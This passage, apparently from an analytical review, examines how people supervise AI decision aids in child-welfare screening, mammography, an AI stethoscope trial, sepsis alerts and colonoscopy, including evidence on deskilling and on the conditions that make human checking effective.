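The fault mainly hid the history of families who had one, since a false zero changes nothing for a family whose true count is zero. Workers may be more willing to investigate families with a history, whatever the score. One result suggests this: among families whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was. If the display had so little influence on these decisions, it is unclear why the share rose when the program was introduced. The researchers could not check this because nobody can reconstruct the wrong scores that the program would have displayed before August 2016.

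There is also weaker evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high. They still investigated 57 per cent of the families the program marked by mistake, and below the top scores they showed little sign of correcting overestimates. An unnecessary investigation can harm a family, though it is usually less dangerous than leaving a child with violent parents.

"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the score the program should have produced, and that score is itself a prediction. Some scores differed because the records had changed by the time the researchers recalculated, for example when the county had identified a different person as the abuser. The study also did not compare these workers with workers who lacked access to the records, or with workers who had never done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues name access, time and experience as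 likely reasons for the good result, but they could not test them separately.

### Mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to either this practice or screening in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women.

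The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance that the new arrangement would count as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard. The 12 per cent difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance, although the news site ecancer reported that AI had reduced later diagnoses by that amount.

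Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. Both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. In an earlier analysis, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

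These figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 260 in the other, while the AI group had only slightly fewer interval cancers, about 82 compared with 93. Most of the roughly 80 extra cancers would probably not have been detected within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save some of these women, but others may have had cancers that grew too slowly ever to harm them. The trial has not yet shown how many women fall into each category.

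#### More than advice

Radiologists could accept or dismiss the marks on the images. The risk score had a more direct effect because, according to Lund University, it determined whether one or two radiologists would read the examination. The AI therefore set the level of human supervision for each examination, as well as being supervised itself. It could not clear a woman on its own, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

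A wrong low score could therefore do harm in two ways, because the radiologist would probably see no mark on the cancer and no colleague would read the film after her. In the British experiment with an older aid, film readers missed more cancers when the aid marked nothing. The MASAI results were good even with any harm of this kind included, so they are strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. However, they don't include a catch rate, and they can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the riskier films to two readers.

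### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports on TRICORDER, a British trial of a stethoscope designed to aid general practitioners. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of a patient's heart sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no answers, one each for weak pumping, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) and valve disease.

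The researchers randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as before. Together, the practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients. Over the next 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was 6 per cent lower in the practices with the stethoscope. That difference could be due to chance, but the data make an overall increase of more than about 2 per cent unlikely. The stethoscope made no difference to whether patients received their diagnosis in the community or in hospital.

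The practices recorded 12,725 examinations with the AI stethoscope, or about 13 for each of the 972 users, roughly one a month. Even if no patient had the test twice, fewer than 2 per cent of registered patients had it. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to doctors not using the device consistently.

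If doctors normally diagnose heart failure in five of every 1,000 patients a year, the practices with the stethoscope would make about 3,500 diagnoses without using it. To raise that number by 10 per cent, the device would have to reveal 350 more patients in 12,725 examinations, or one in 36. With ten times as many examinations, one in 360 would be enough.

Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope did have higher detection rates for all three conditions. But the doctors chose whom to examine, and they may have used the device when a patient was already short of breath. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only for those in the records. Low use is a likely explanation for the main result, though the trial did not randomly vary how often doctors used the device.

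Most of the time, these doctors never asked for the stethoscope's advice, a possibility missing from the common belief that people either obey decision aids or ignore them. A study of only the 12,725 examinations done with the stethoscope would have made it look successful, because it would have left out the appointments at which doctors did not use it.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in deaths. Many American hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely.

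In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. An independent external validation in 2021 found that the model performed poorly, and more validations followed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in different hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 on the scale used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

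The model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, which was a suspected weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order is not independent confirmation.

A 2022 study of another program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), instead examined what led clinicians to adopt the program and how it affected the timing of treatment. The two kinds of study complement each other. An accurate alert is useless if nobody responds to it, but a study of responses can make an alert look better than it is, because staff may respond fastest to patients who are obviously ill and would have been treated early anyway.

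#### The second version of Epic's model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the health system, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Reported results for TREWS and a few other recent programs had generally been better than those for either version.

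For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases before they met the criteria for sepsis. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who did not develop it. Across the four systems, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

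The real share of missed cases is higher, because the model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at one system and 30 per cent at Michigan. When they are counted as missed, the model caught about 54 per cent of cases at the first system and 42 per cent at Michigan.

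Counting patients also understates the number of false alarms, because the model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

The way the researchers identified sepsis could bias these figures in either direction. A patient counted as a case only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, so that a false alarm counted as a correct one. Untreated patients with sepsis did not count as missed cases. The share of patients with sepsis did not rise when the new version arrived, which makes it less likely that many false alarms were counted as correct.

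#### How staff respond

The model's correct alerts usually came before staff first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. The typical correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before they ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. That is enough time to examine a patient and start treatment.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether staff used this time or whether fewer patients died. Researchers know much more about how often sepsis alerts are wrong than about how staff respond to them. At Michigan, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about seven times in eight, and might easily get into the habit. Dismissing them could still be a bad policy, because missing a case of sepsis is much worse than spending a few minutes at the bedside.

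### Finding growths without the aid

The best-known measurement of deskilling in medicine comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

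Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

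#### Objections

The centres also became busier at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill within three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

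The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would be expected if their autumn rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A further result makes the cause harder to identify. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, a difference that could be due to chance. Before they had any AI, they had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the doctors had become so much worse at searching that the AI could not make up for it. But both rates would also have been low if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

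Doctors in randomised trials of such systems often work with the AI on some days and without it on others. If the deskilling is real and makes them worse on the days without the AI, the comparison will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on the system to spot growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the system fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular work with it switched off, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish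 whether the effect was real.

#### Later studies

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. A larger study has since looked for deskilling and failed to find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

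| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary loss of attention could appear only in the Polish study. The Norwegian data are also compatible with a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. They also saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease in that phase, which could have raised their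 detection rate.

Two other studies are somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

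### Why the outcomes differed

The cases differ in most of the conditions that supporters of human supervision consider important.

| Case | Time to check | Independent evidence | Wrong advice | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Enough to open the records | The call and the family's full records | Some scores, usually by a little | Yes, with approval for the highest scores |
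| MASAI | Normal reading time | The radiologist's own reading of the image | Measured only for AI and radiologists together | Over the marks, but the AI set the number of readers |
| TRICORDER | A routine appointment | Symptoms and the doctor's own examination | Not what limited the main result | Complete, including not using the device |
| Sepsis alerts | A few hours, if staff respond at once | The patient, though staff and model share many records | About 74 to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis | Yes |
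| Colonoscopy | Moments during the examination | The same picture, without the marks | Not what the study measured | Yes |

The Allegheny study gives the best support for the importance of independent evidence. Workers treated families with the same displayed score differently, and in the right direction for many of those whose scores were too low, so they must have used other information. The study does not show whether the call or the records helped more.

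Time probably mattered too, since workers with a few seconds could not have opened the records. But no one at the county varied how much time workers had. Although the crews at Überlingen had far less time, too much else differed for a comparison to isolate its effect.

Freedom to refuse the advice was not sufficient. General practitioners had more of it than anyone else in the table, and many chose not to use the device. In Allegheny, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close reports marked for mandatory investigation, but they still closed about a third of them. They might have closed more without this requirement, but the data cannot show this because the requirement applied only to the program's highest scores.

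Frequent false alarms may lead staff to ignore sepsis alerts. The studies of Epic's model do not show whether this happens, because they measured the alarms but not how staff responded to them. Comparing hospitals with the Allegheny hotline cannot show it either, because the work, the staff and the consequences of a mistake all differ.

Only MASAI and TRICORDER used random assignment. MASAI therefore supports the claim that its arrangement led to more cancers being detected, and TRICORDER supports the claim that providing stethoscopes and training did not increase diagnoses. Both trials measured the combined effect of everything the researchers introduced. A hospital group could test the effect of false alarms by randomly assigning different alert thresholds to its wards and measuring how quickly staff in each ward reached the patients who really had sepsis.
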